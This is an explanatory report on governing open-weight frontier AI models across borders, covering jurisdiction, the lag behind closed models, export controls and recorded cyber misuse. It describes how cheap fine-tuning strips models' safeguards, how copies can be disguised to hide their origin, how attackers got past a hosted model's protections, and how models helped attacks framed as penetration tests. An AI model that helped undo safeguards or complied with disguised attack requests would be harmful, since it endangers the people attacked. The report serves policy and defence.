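# International governance of open-weight frontier AI models and the lessons of nonproliferation regimes

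## Open-weight models and the borders they cross

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone may download and run. The developer may also publish the training data and the code, but some do not. Most frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability available at the time, are closed. Customers send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers, but never receive a copy of the model. A smaller group of companies, most of the leading ones Chinese, publish the weights of models that trail the closed ones by some months.

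International governance of these models covers the national laws, treaties and informal arrangements through which states try to influence who publishes weights, who receives them and what people do with them. No treaty deals specifically with open-weight models. Many proposals borrow from the nonproliferation regimes, which are agreements to slow the spread of missiles and of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Those regimes deal largely with materials and equipment that customs officers can, at least in principle, stop at a border, whereas weights are files that can pass through several countries in an afternoon.

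### What a release hands over

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the multipliers, and they start as random numbers. The training program makes the model predict the next fragment of a text (a token), measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the working model consists of the weights and the architecture, which specifies how the layers connect. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

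Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this process takes, and several laws use it to set the threshold at which duties begin. A common approximation is six operations per active weight per token. A model that uses 30 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's closed GPT-5, released in August 2025, but marks that figure as speculative. A threshold between these two estimates would cover GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, even though the models score 150 and 148 on Epoch's index of general capability.

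Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further to change what it does, for example to teach it medical vocabulary or to stop it refusing certain requests. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by merging the weights of several others or by compressing one so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, doesn't require access to the other model's weights. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their recent progress to distillation, which several of them deny.

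The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer of a closed model can monitor use, filter requests, ban users, fix safeguards when someone finds a flaw, and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends this control, because copies run on private machines. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, stays in the published file, but people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. Many users want a model its developer can't control, because their data stay with them and no provider can change or retire the model they depend on.

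### One model in five countries

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may apply its law to a person or an act. A state may regulate what happens within its territory, including on servers there, and it may regulate its citizens and companies wherever they act. Under the effects principle, it may also regulate conduct abroad that does harm at home, though states disagree about how direct or serious the harm must be. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey prosecute a French officer after a collision on the high seas because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship. A state can also make compliance a condition of selling to its residents, as the European Union does in much of its product law, although this is strictly a form of territorial jurisdiction. All of these grounds concern the power to make rules. The *Lotus* court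 also insisted that a state cannot enforce its rules in another state's territory without that state's consent, so its police cannot act there on their own authority.

Suppose a company in Shanghai trains a model called Tern. The company is Chinese, and its engineers and machines are in China, so China can inspect, license or forbid the work. Some of the inputs come from abroad, including American-designed chips, web pages from all over the world, and perhaps the outputs of an American model, used for distillation. The United States can put conditions on the chips through the companies that sell them, but this gives it only indirect influence over the training run.

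The company uploads Tern to a model hub, a website that hosts weights for download. The hub's operator is American and keeps its servers in Virginia, so the upload sends a terabyte of weights out of China. China can treat the upload as an export and punish the uploader, over whom it has jurisdiction by both territory and nationality. The United States has jurisdiction over the hub on the same two grounds and could order it to take the file down, but by then people in other countries may have copies. Each foreign download sends the weights across another border, and the hub often knows little more about the recipient than an account name and a network address.

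A programmer in São Paulo downloads Tern, fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples until it no longer refuses to write attack code, and posts the modified model under a new name. The original weights have entered Brazil and a modified set has left. Brazil has jurisdiction by territory and, if the programmer is a citizen, by nationality. China would have to base jurisdiction on effects within its territory, and here there are none. The Shanghai company might sue for breach of licence, but only if its licence forbade the change. Epoch AI's table of models lists Google's Gemma 4 as open weights with restrictions on use, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as open weights without them.

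Next, a criminal group rents chips in a Malaysian data centre under false names and loads the derivative model onto them. Weights, instructions and payment flow into Malaysia, and finished attack code flows out. Malaysia has jurisdiction over the data centre because it is on Malaysian territory. If the operator belongs to an American cloud company, the United States can claim jurisdiction over the parent company based on its nationality. But the operator only rents out machines and need not know which model a tenant runs. The developer does not have to take part either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the United States government's AI testing body, reports that it ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud machines for its own evaluation. A criminal tenant could do the same with the same file.

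The attack encrypts the records of hospitals in Germany. Network traffic crosses the last border, and then a ransom goes the other way. Germany can claim territorial jurisdiction because the crime was completed there, and effects jurisdiction over everyone further up the path. But it does not know who the attackers are. It needs Brazil's cooperation to reach the programmer and Malaysia's to get the data-centre logs. If the Shanghai company sells a hosted version of Tern to European customers, Germany can use market access as leverage through the European Union. If the company only posted free weights on an American website and has no office or assets in Europe, a fine would be hard to collect.

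In this story, the harm falls on Germany, which had the least control over what led to it, while China, which had the most control over the release, is unharmed. If the company had kept Tern on its own servers, the criminals would have needed accounts there, the company could have seen and blocked their requests, and Germany would have had one firm and one government to press.

### Who releases the strongest models

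Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. In late-2026 rankings reported by Tom's Hardware, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the top open-weight model, with 47 points on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, has 65. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi are the other main Chinese developers.

The leading model in the group changes quickly, at least in cyber capability, which governments have tested most. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in that domain when it was released in June 2026. Kimi K3 overtook it in July. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by 17 September CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable. A control that named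 particular models would have needed two revisions between June and September.

American companies also publish weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. Amazon has a model called Ergo, and the start-up Thinking Machines recently released Inkling 2 Mini, which Tom's Hardware rates on par with a small Alibaba model. Mistral AI in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates published earlier models. Chinese companies do not always publish weights, and Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 only through its own servers. Each company decides model by model whether to publish.

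### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates of the lag run from about two months to about eight. They come from Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI, and from two later sources. The first, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, is another Epoch measurement. The second is a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, which is weaker evidence because this report relies on a summary of it on a Japanese news aggregator, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

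| Source | Date (2026) | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight against best closed model, general index | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro against leading US models, five domains | about 8 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 against closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
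| HeadTopics (Raschka's tracker) | December | Open-weight models on their release day, fixed general index | mostly 2 to 6 months |

The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which several of these groups tested, show how much of the spread comes from the tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched closed models about two months older. On AISI's short cyber tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On AISI's long simulated attacks, it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at the time. CAISI found it comparable to GPT-5, which was eight months older.

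Part of the explanation is whether a developer could have prepared for the test. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI then combined the results using item response theory, a method from school examinations. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. On the resulting scale, where 200 points triple the odds of success, GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times those of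 DeepSeek V4 Pro.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understated the gap, by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poor installation can lower the scores. CAISI guarded against this by first reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

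The estimated lag also depends on the statistical rule for "catching up". For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted the open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous, and requiring a strictly higher score increases the estimated lag from four months to six. Epoch adds that its figure may still be too low because laboratories do not always release their best closed models.

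Raschka's tracker, by contrast, measures an open-weight model's lag on its release day, when the lag is shortest. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, it matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but the same comparison gave a lag of 93 days. A lag in months also doesn't show how far an open-weight model trails the best closed model. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, at 51 points, while the top closed model already had 60.

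On some tests the lag disappears. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in front-end coding tests. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that the model never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. But in November the security firm A Security found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at exploiting flaws planted in purpose-built web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The firm had built its own system of four agents around each model and tested none from Anthropic, so the result is weak evidence about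 the frontier as a whole.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. Epoch's estimate for general capability rose from an average of three months (January 2023 to October 2025) to four, while AISI's estimate for cyber capability fell from between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 to between 4 and 7. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the gap between American and Chinese scores on the benchmark LiveBench shrank from 15% to 3% during 2026, though a gap in points does not convert into months. Tom's Hardware expects the lag to reach nine months as chips become scarcer and distillation harder, but does not explain how it arrived at that number. Based on the measured figures, four to eight months is a reasonable working range for general capability, and the private tests suggest the upper half of that range.

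For governments, the lag sets the length of the adaptation period, the time defenders have to prepare between a capability's first appearance in a few closed models and its wide availability. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models had made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's findings, provided a partial answer by October. It includes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

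Outside testers have far less time with the open-weight model itself. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI issued their assessment on 23 July. They had run only a selective set of tests because the way the model was hosted did not allow the rest.

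## Copying, modifying and tracing published weights

After Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, it could fix the version on its own servers but not the copies on other people's machines.

### Control that ends with the download

A developer that regrets a release can delete its own copy and ask the model hub to take the file down, but users who have already downloaded the file keep their copies and can upload them elsewhere. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model once its weights are public.

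Ordinary software is also hard to withdraw once it has been published, as the case of ARTEX shows. ARTEX is an open-source program that lets language models carry out penetration tests, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. A user called Autumn-27 released it on the code-hosting site GitHub in July 2026, and within weeks attackers were using it on systems without the owners' permission. The author took the original down in October, but modified copies still circulate, including ScopeWeaver and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Weights are much larger files and cost more to host, which slows their recirculation but does not stop it.

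The developer also cannot rely on updates to fix a flaw, because each user decides whether to install the corrected version, and a user who finds the flaw useful will keep the old one.

A company can monitor and ban users only if they reach the model through the company's servers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises advice from three American agencies on how providers can catch customers who distil their models. The warning signs include accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that hit their limit almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act in sync. A provider can then vary its answers or quietly route suspected accounts to a weaker model. Providers can watch for attackers in much the same way. A third company that downloads an open-weight model and rents out access to it can also monitor and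 ban its customers. But a banned customer can move to another host or download the weights and run the model privately.

Licence terms remain in force after publication, but to enforce them the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and sue in a court with jurisdiction over that person. This is realistic when a company sells a product under its own name, but close to hopeless when the breach comes from an anonymous account in another country. It is also unclear in many countries whether copyright protects weights, since an automated process produces them. Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds the people who accepted the terms but may not bind someone who got the file from a friend.

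### How cheaply fine-tuning removes model safeguards

Model safeguards are easy to reverse largely because most developers add them after the model has absorbed its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning usually leaves the underlying abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper". A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous subject therefore still has the knowledge, and a little more training can make the model share it again. Several studies have found that even ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated material, such as when a company adapts a model to its own documents, can undo safeguards by accident.

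Fine-tuning attacks on a model's safeguards cost little. O'Brien and colleagues ran unusually long attacks on models with 6.9 billion weights. Each attack used about 305 million tokens and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, each would cost roughly $100. Most safeguards fail much sooner. In a survey of earlier work, O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred training steps, and often within a few dozen. The long attacks ran for more than 9,000 steps, so 300 steps of the same size would cost about $3, and 30 steps about 30 cents.

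These prices are for a small model. A model that uses 30 billion weights per token needs more than four times as much arithmetic for each token, and one with a trillion weights in total needs many chips just to hold them. Even so, the long attacks used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues trained their models. Testing the published version therefore reveals little about what the model will do after a hostile user has modified it, so some proposals would have testers fine-tune it the same way before release.

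### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers have tried to make the late-stage protections harder to remove. One of the better-performing methods, circuit breaking, works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that it computes while processing a text. The developer trains small add-on modules at several layers to preserve the activations for harmless text but turn those for text on the dangerous subject in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that later layers can no longer use them. In a refinement called latent adversarial training, the developer simulates an attacker by searching for small disturbances to the activations that bring out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them.

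Both methods hold up fairly well against people who can only type questions, but much worse against people who can change the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on general encyclopaedia text unrelated to the protected subject, circuit breaking quickly stopped working. They left out another well-known method, TAR, because it was expensive and delicate to train. Earlier tests had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

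### Leaving the dangerous material out

Fine-tuning cannot uncover knowledge that was never in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch on data filtered to remove biology that might help someone build a weapon.

Their filter has two stages, because running a careful check on hundreds of millions of documents would be slow. A simple program first looks for words from a list that another language model compiled from about 24,000 specialist papers. Documents with fewer than two of these words pass, and about 92% did. A small classifier, trained on some 198,000 labelled examples, then estimates whether each remaining document contains the unwanted material. The whole process added less than 1% to the training compute. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had caught. These documents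 made up 8.4% of the main training set and must have included plenty of harmless biology.

The researchers tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this set, against 25% for blind guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder format that never shows the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as chance in the harder format, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

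The filtered models also withstood the long attacks, in which up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject did not restore their knowledge to the unfiltered model's level. This made them more than ten times as resistant as the circuit-breaking models. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text had no effect. The filtered models resisted best in every attack except one, in which the researchers manipulated the activations directly during a multiple-choice test.

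Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant scientific abstract well when the researchers gave them the text. An agent with a search engine could find such texts itself, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could also use the search engine directly, so the model may not add much. Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the supplied text, so the two methods are complementary. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers also tried to lower the models' scores by teaching them false biology, but this often raised the scores instead.

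The evidence comes from small models and a quiz, so there is little direct evidence on whether a much larger model could reason its way to the missing facts. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Weapons biology has a fairly distinct literature, but the ability to break into computers grows largely out of ordinary programming, which a developer could hardly remove from a model it hopes to sell to programmers. Filtering also has to happen before training, so no government, model hub or later user can add it to a model that is already public. A state worried about foreign releases therefore has to rely on the foreign developer to filter the data.

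### Working out where a model came from

Suppose German police obtain the model used to attack the country's hospitals and want to know whether it descends from Tern. The model hub is the easiest place to look. Uploaders can name the parent model on a derivative's page, and hubs use these entries to draw family trees. The entries are voluntary, so someone who wants to hide a model's origin will leave the field blank. Hubs also store a short digital fingerprint of each file, which can be used to find exact copies under any name but changes completely if a single weight changes.

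Comparing the weights themselves is far more reliable. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even when they share an architecture. Fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly from where they were. An investigator can take the same block of weights from each model, write them as two long lists *a* and *b*, and compute their cosine similarity:

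cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ*aᵢ*² × Σ*bᵢ*²)

The similarity is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. With *n* weights in each list, chance typically moves it about 1/√*n* away from 0. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, that is about 0.0002, so a similarity of 0.9 leaves no practical doubt that the models are related. Compressed and merged copies can still be detected, because compression only rounds the weights and a merged model resembles each of the models it was made from. Someone could disguise a copy by shuffling the order of its internal units, which doesn't change its answers, but an investigator can often match the units up again.

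Comparing two models' weights can show that they are related, but investigators need release dates or other records to tell which was derived from the other. The comparison also requires both sets of weights, and an attacker running a private derivative model will not hand its weights over.

Distillation leaves no trace of this kind, because the new model starts from its own random weights. The American agencies' advisory claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that Z.ai had distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. The signs of distillation that Help Net Security lists are patterns in accounts and requests, which only the providers of the American models can see. Nobody can confirm the claim by comparing the published Chinese weights with the American ones, because the American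 weights are secret.

A watermark is a mark that a developer adds so that it can recognise its model later. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, and the software that runs the model slightly favours one half. An unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favoured ones, give or take 7, so a passage with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked model. But the user of an open-weight model controls the software and can skip this step. A developer can instead train the mark into the weights, for example as a fixed reply to a secret question, although further fine-tuning may erase it. Even a mark that survives identifies only the model, so Germany would learn that the attackers had used a descendant of Tern, but not who modified it in Brazil or who ran it in Malaysia.

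### Recorded misuse across borders

Investigators have mostly learned which models attackers use from the attackers' own mistakes. Between May and August 2026, the American security firm CrowdStrike found four groups that had left their attack software in publicly visible folders, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026). The groups used AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out each action. kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* identifies Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as the main tool in all four cases.

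Four attackers got past the protections on Claude, a closed, hosted model whose weights Anthropic does not publish. One group stole credentials from at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina, and patient records from at least one. Another, probably Chinese-speaking, broke into government bodies in two countries. An attacker in Indonesia with little technical knowledge got into several Indonesian government domains with the help of 819 ready-made instruction files, most of them from public websites. A Russian-speaking group took corporate customers' data from an American software supplier. The second group also reached Claude through a proxy service in China. When an attacker uses a reseller like this, the provider may be able to ban only the reseller's account.

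The largest recorded campaign with an open-weight model began on 17 October 2026. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to Vapor Panda, the firm's name for a China-linked espionage group. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* reports that over 11 days one installation of the AI-driven ARTEX software attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, American defence companies and telecoms providers. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

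CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of the organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives a much higher figure of about 140 compromised targets, taken from the news site CyberScoop. That count includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers had got in, so nine is the safer number. The speed is less in doubt. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard issues up to 40 commands an hour, and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The attacks still needed people, and iTnews quotes Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group as saying there is no evidence yet of hacking without a human in the loop.

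Public evidence does not show whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used a hosted service, though the difference matters a good deal. CrowdStrike, quoted by Help Net Security, predicts that China-linked groups will keep adopting tools such as ARTEX and "pairing them with commercially available LLMs". That may suggest a paid service, but DeepSeek sells access to models whose weights it also publishes. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside providers, including any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. Common programs for running downloaded weights offer the same interface, so ARTEX can work with either hosted or downloaded models. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* comes closest to an answer. A single intrusion used about 1.4 billion tokens of input, and the newspaper says that the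 group may have cut the cost by running models on its own machines, and may also have paid for subscriptions to other models.

If DeepSeek hosted the model, it had the attackers' requests on its servers and could have closed their accounts, and the Chinese government could have ordered it to. The case would then resemble the four involving Claude. If another company hosted the published weights, that company and its government could have intervened in the same way. Publication took away everyone's power to intervene only if the group ran the model itself, so the campaign is not yet proof of harm from open weights.

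Attackers using ARTEX also had little need to remove model safeguards. In a notice of 13 November, the FBI said DeepSeek's Flash models were dominant on the attackers' installations it had examined. It attributed this to the models' capability, low price and lack of visible resistance when users describe an attack as a penetration test. Safeguards that survive fine-tuning would not help where a model already complies with such requests.

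Other ARTEX campaigns clearly relied on hosted models. Cybernews' *AI credential theft campaign used stolen API keys to scale* describes an operation whose agents stole access keys from companies that pay for AI services. The attackers used the keys to pay for more model use and to search for more keys. Amazon says it disrupted the operation on 5 November. Here the providers could see every request, although the requests appeared to come from legitimate customers.

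Some evidence also points the other way. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that, according to the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI. The firm says DeepSeek's models are popular with Chinese hackers partly because users can customise them, which suggests that some groups work with the weights. But its researchers could not always tell which model a group had used.

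The clearest hint of a privately run model comes from a smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The security firm Kaspersky attributes the campaign to Chinese-speaking operators. Help Net Security writes that the language model ran on the attackers' own server. If the model did run there, rather than the server passing requests to a provider elsewhere, the attackers must have had a copy of the weights. The article does not name the model.

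## United States export controls and the exemption for published weights

The United States already uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. The regulations cover goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR do not apply to published information, so open-weight models fall almost entirely outside them.

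### Four questions for an exporter

An exporter works through four questions to determine whether a transaction needs a licence, and can stop at the first answer of no.

The regulations apply to items, meaning commodities, software and technology, so an exporter first checks whether it is providing one. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Services do not count as items. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that a company renting out computing power was not subject to the regulations, because it sent the customer no commodity, software or technology.

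The next question is whether the item is "subject to the EAR". Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* lists four groups of items that are subject to it: items of American origin, items exported from the United States, foreign-made items with more than a minimal share of American content, and some foreign-made items that are the direct product of American technology or equipment. The last group falls under foreign direct product rules. Under such a rule, a chip made in a Taiwanese factory with American tools can be subject to American law even if it has never been in the United States.

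The third question is whether an export has occurred. Sending an item out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's latest citizenship or permanent residence, so a California laboratory that gives controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer is treated as exporting it to Brazil. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that deemed exports do not include object code, the form of a program that machines run and people can hardly read.

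Finally, the exporter determines whether the export needs a licence. The exporter finds the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) on the BIS Commerce Control List, checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination, and looks for exceptions. An unlisted item may still need a licence because of who will receive it or how they will use it. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

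### What counts as published

Under the published exclusion in section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), technology or software is not subject to the EAR if someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exclusion has exceptions, chiefly for some encryption software, but none for unusually dangerous information, so it covers even a published model that can turn security fixes into working attacks.

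A developer needs no export licence to publish model weights, because publication itself takes them outside the regulations. However, Mondaq notes that the terms of the model's own licence can affect whether the weights count as published. If a developer makes users apply for access through a model hub and turns some of them away, the weights probably do not count as published. Terms that only limit use, such as a ban on military work, are harder to classify because they do not necessarily restrict whom a user may pass the weights to.

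### The January 2025 control on weights

A week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created an entry, ECCN 4E091, that covered the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

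BIS chose the weights because the other parts of a model are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored smaller models around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones. Exporters needed a licence for every destination. BIS would presume approval for 18 allies, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, and denial for all other countries. Under a licence exception, many companies based in those 18 countries did not have to apply if they met security conditions. American and allied companies did not need licences for their own foreign employees, even though giving those employees access to the weights would be a deemed export. The rule added no restrictions on using a model over the internet.

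The rule counted the usual six operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, and it included later fine-tuning. To account for distillation, BIS required that if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished text from a single other model, the developer add the operations spent generating that text. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

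Training compute is a rough guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts GPT-5 below the threshold. If that is right, the control would not have covered GPT-5's weights, although it was meant for the generation of models after those of early 2025.

### Why BIS left open weights out

A note to the entry exempted published weights by referring to section 734.7. BIS also justified the exemption on the grounds that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of unlicensed publication outweighed the risks "for now". As examples of who benefits, it cited small research groups that study safety, small companies that build translation tools, and governments that want to examine a model for themselves. It promised to keep monitoring the risks.

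This defence is in tension with BIS's case for controlling closed weights. BIS argued that a terrorist group that obtained such weights once could have the model's full abilities permanently, and that further copies would be hard to stop. Publishing weights gives every such group the same access. The case for the exemption therefore depends on open models staying well behind closed ones, and the lag is now four to eight months.

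*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) offers a different explanation for the exemption, which is that nobody can practically contain weights after publication. That is a good reason not to require a license for each later download, but it doesn't explain why a developer should be free to publish the weights in the first place.

### Two further exemptions for closed models

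The control on closed models also depended on the best published model. The entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would require to match the best published model's capability. The working threshold was therefore 10²⁶ operations or this number, whichever was higher, and anyone in the world could raise it by publishing a capable enough model. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal closed weights when better ones were publicly available.

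The exemption depends on the number of operations used to train a model, not its abilities. BIS noted that closed developers have secret methods that get more capability out of the same compute. Such a developer could use fewer than *P* operations to train a model stronger than the best published one, and the exemption would still apply.

The other exemption covered closed models built on published ones, such as a company's private version of an open-weight model, as long as the additional training stayed within a limit. The control-list entry, which is the binding text, sets that limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of *P*, whichever is higher. The preamble to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25%. Mondaq's article gives 10²⁵ operations or 10%, whichever is higher, but neither figure appears as a limit on such training in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The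 control-list entry uses 10% only in its test for machine-generated training data.

The exemption would rarely have made a difference. If the additional training stays within 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the total can reach the 10²⁶ threshold only if training the published model took at least 7.5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, so a company could have privately trained it for another sixteen times as many operations before reaching the threshold.

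### Tern under the January 2025 rule

If the rule had been in full force when the Shanghai company trained Tern, the entry would have covered the model's weights as long as they stayed unpublished. Tern uses 100 billion weights per token and trained on 100 trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold. But 15% of the training used unpublished answers from a closed American model that had itself taken 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Adding these brings the total to 1.3 × 10²⁶, plus the operations used to generate the answers, which puts Tern over the threshold.

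The company now wants to send a private copy to its office in Singapore. The weights are an item because BIS classed them as technology. They were made in China, but the AI Diffusion Rule included a foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l), for weights produced abroad. It covered weights above the threshold if the developer had produced them on advanced chips or servers that were themselves subject to the EAR, as American-designed chips generally are. Weights later fine-tuned or compressed on other machines would still have been covered. Sending them from China to Singapore is a reexport. Singapore is not one of the 18 allies and the company's headquarters are in China, so the company needs an American licence and BIS would presume denial. The United States might not be able to find out about the transfer, or to punish a company with no American assets.

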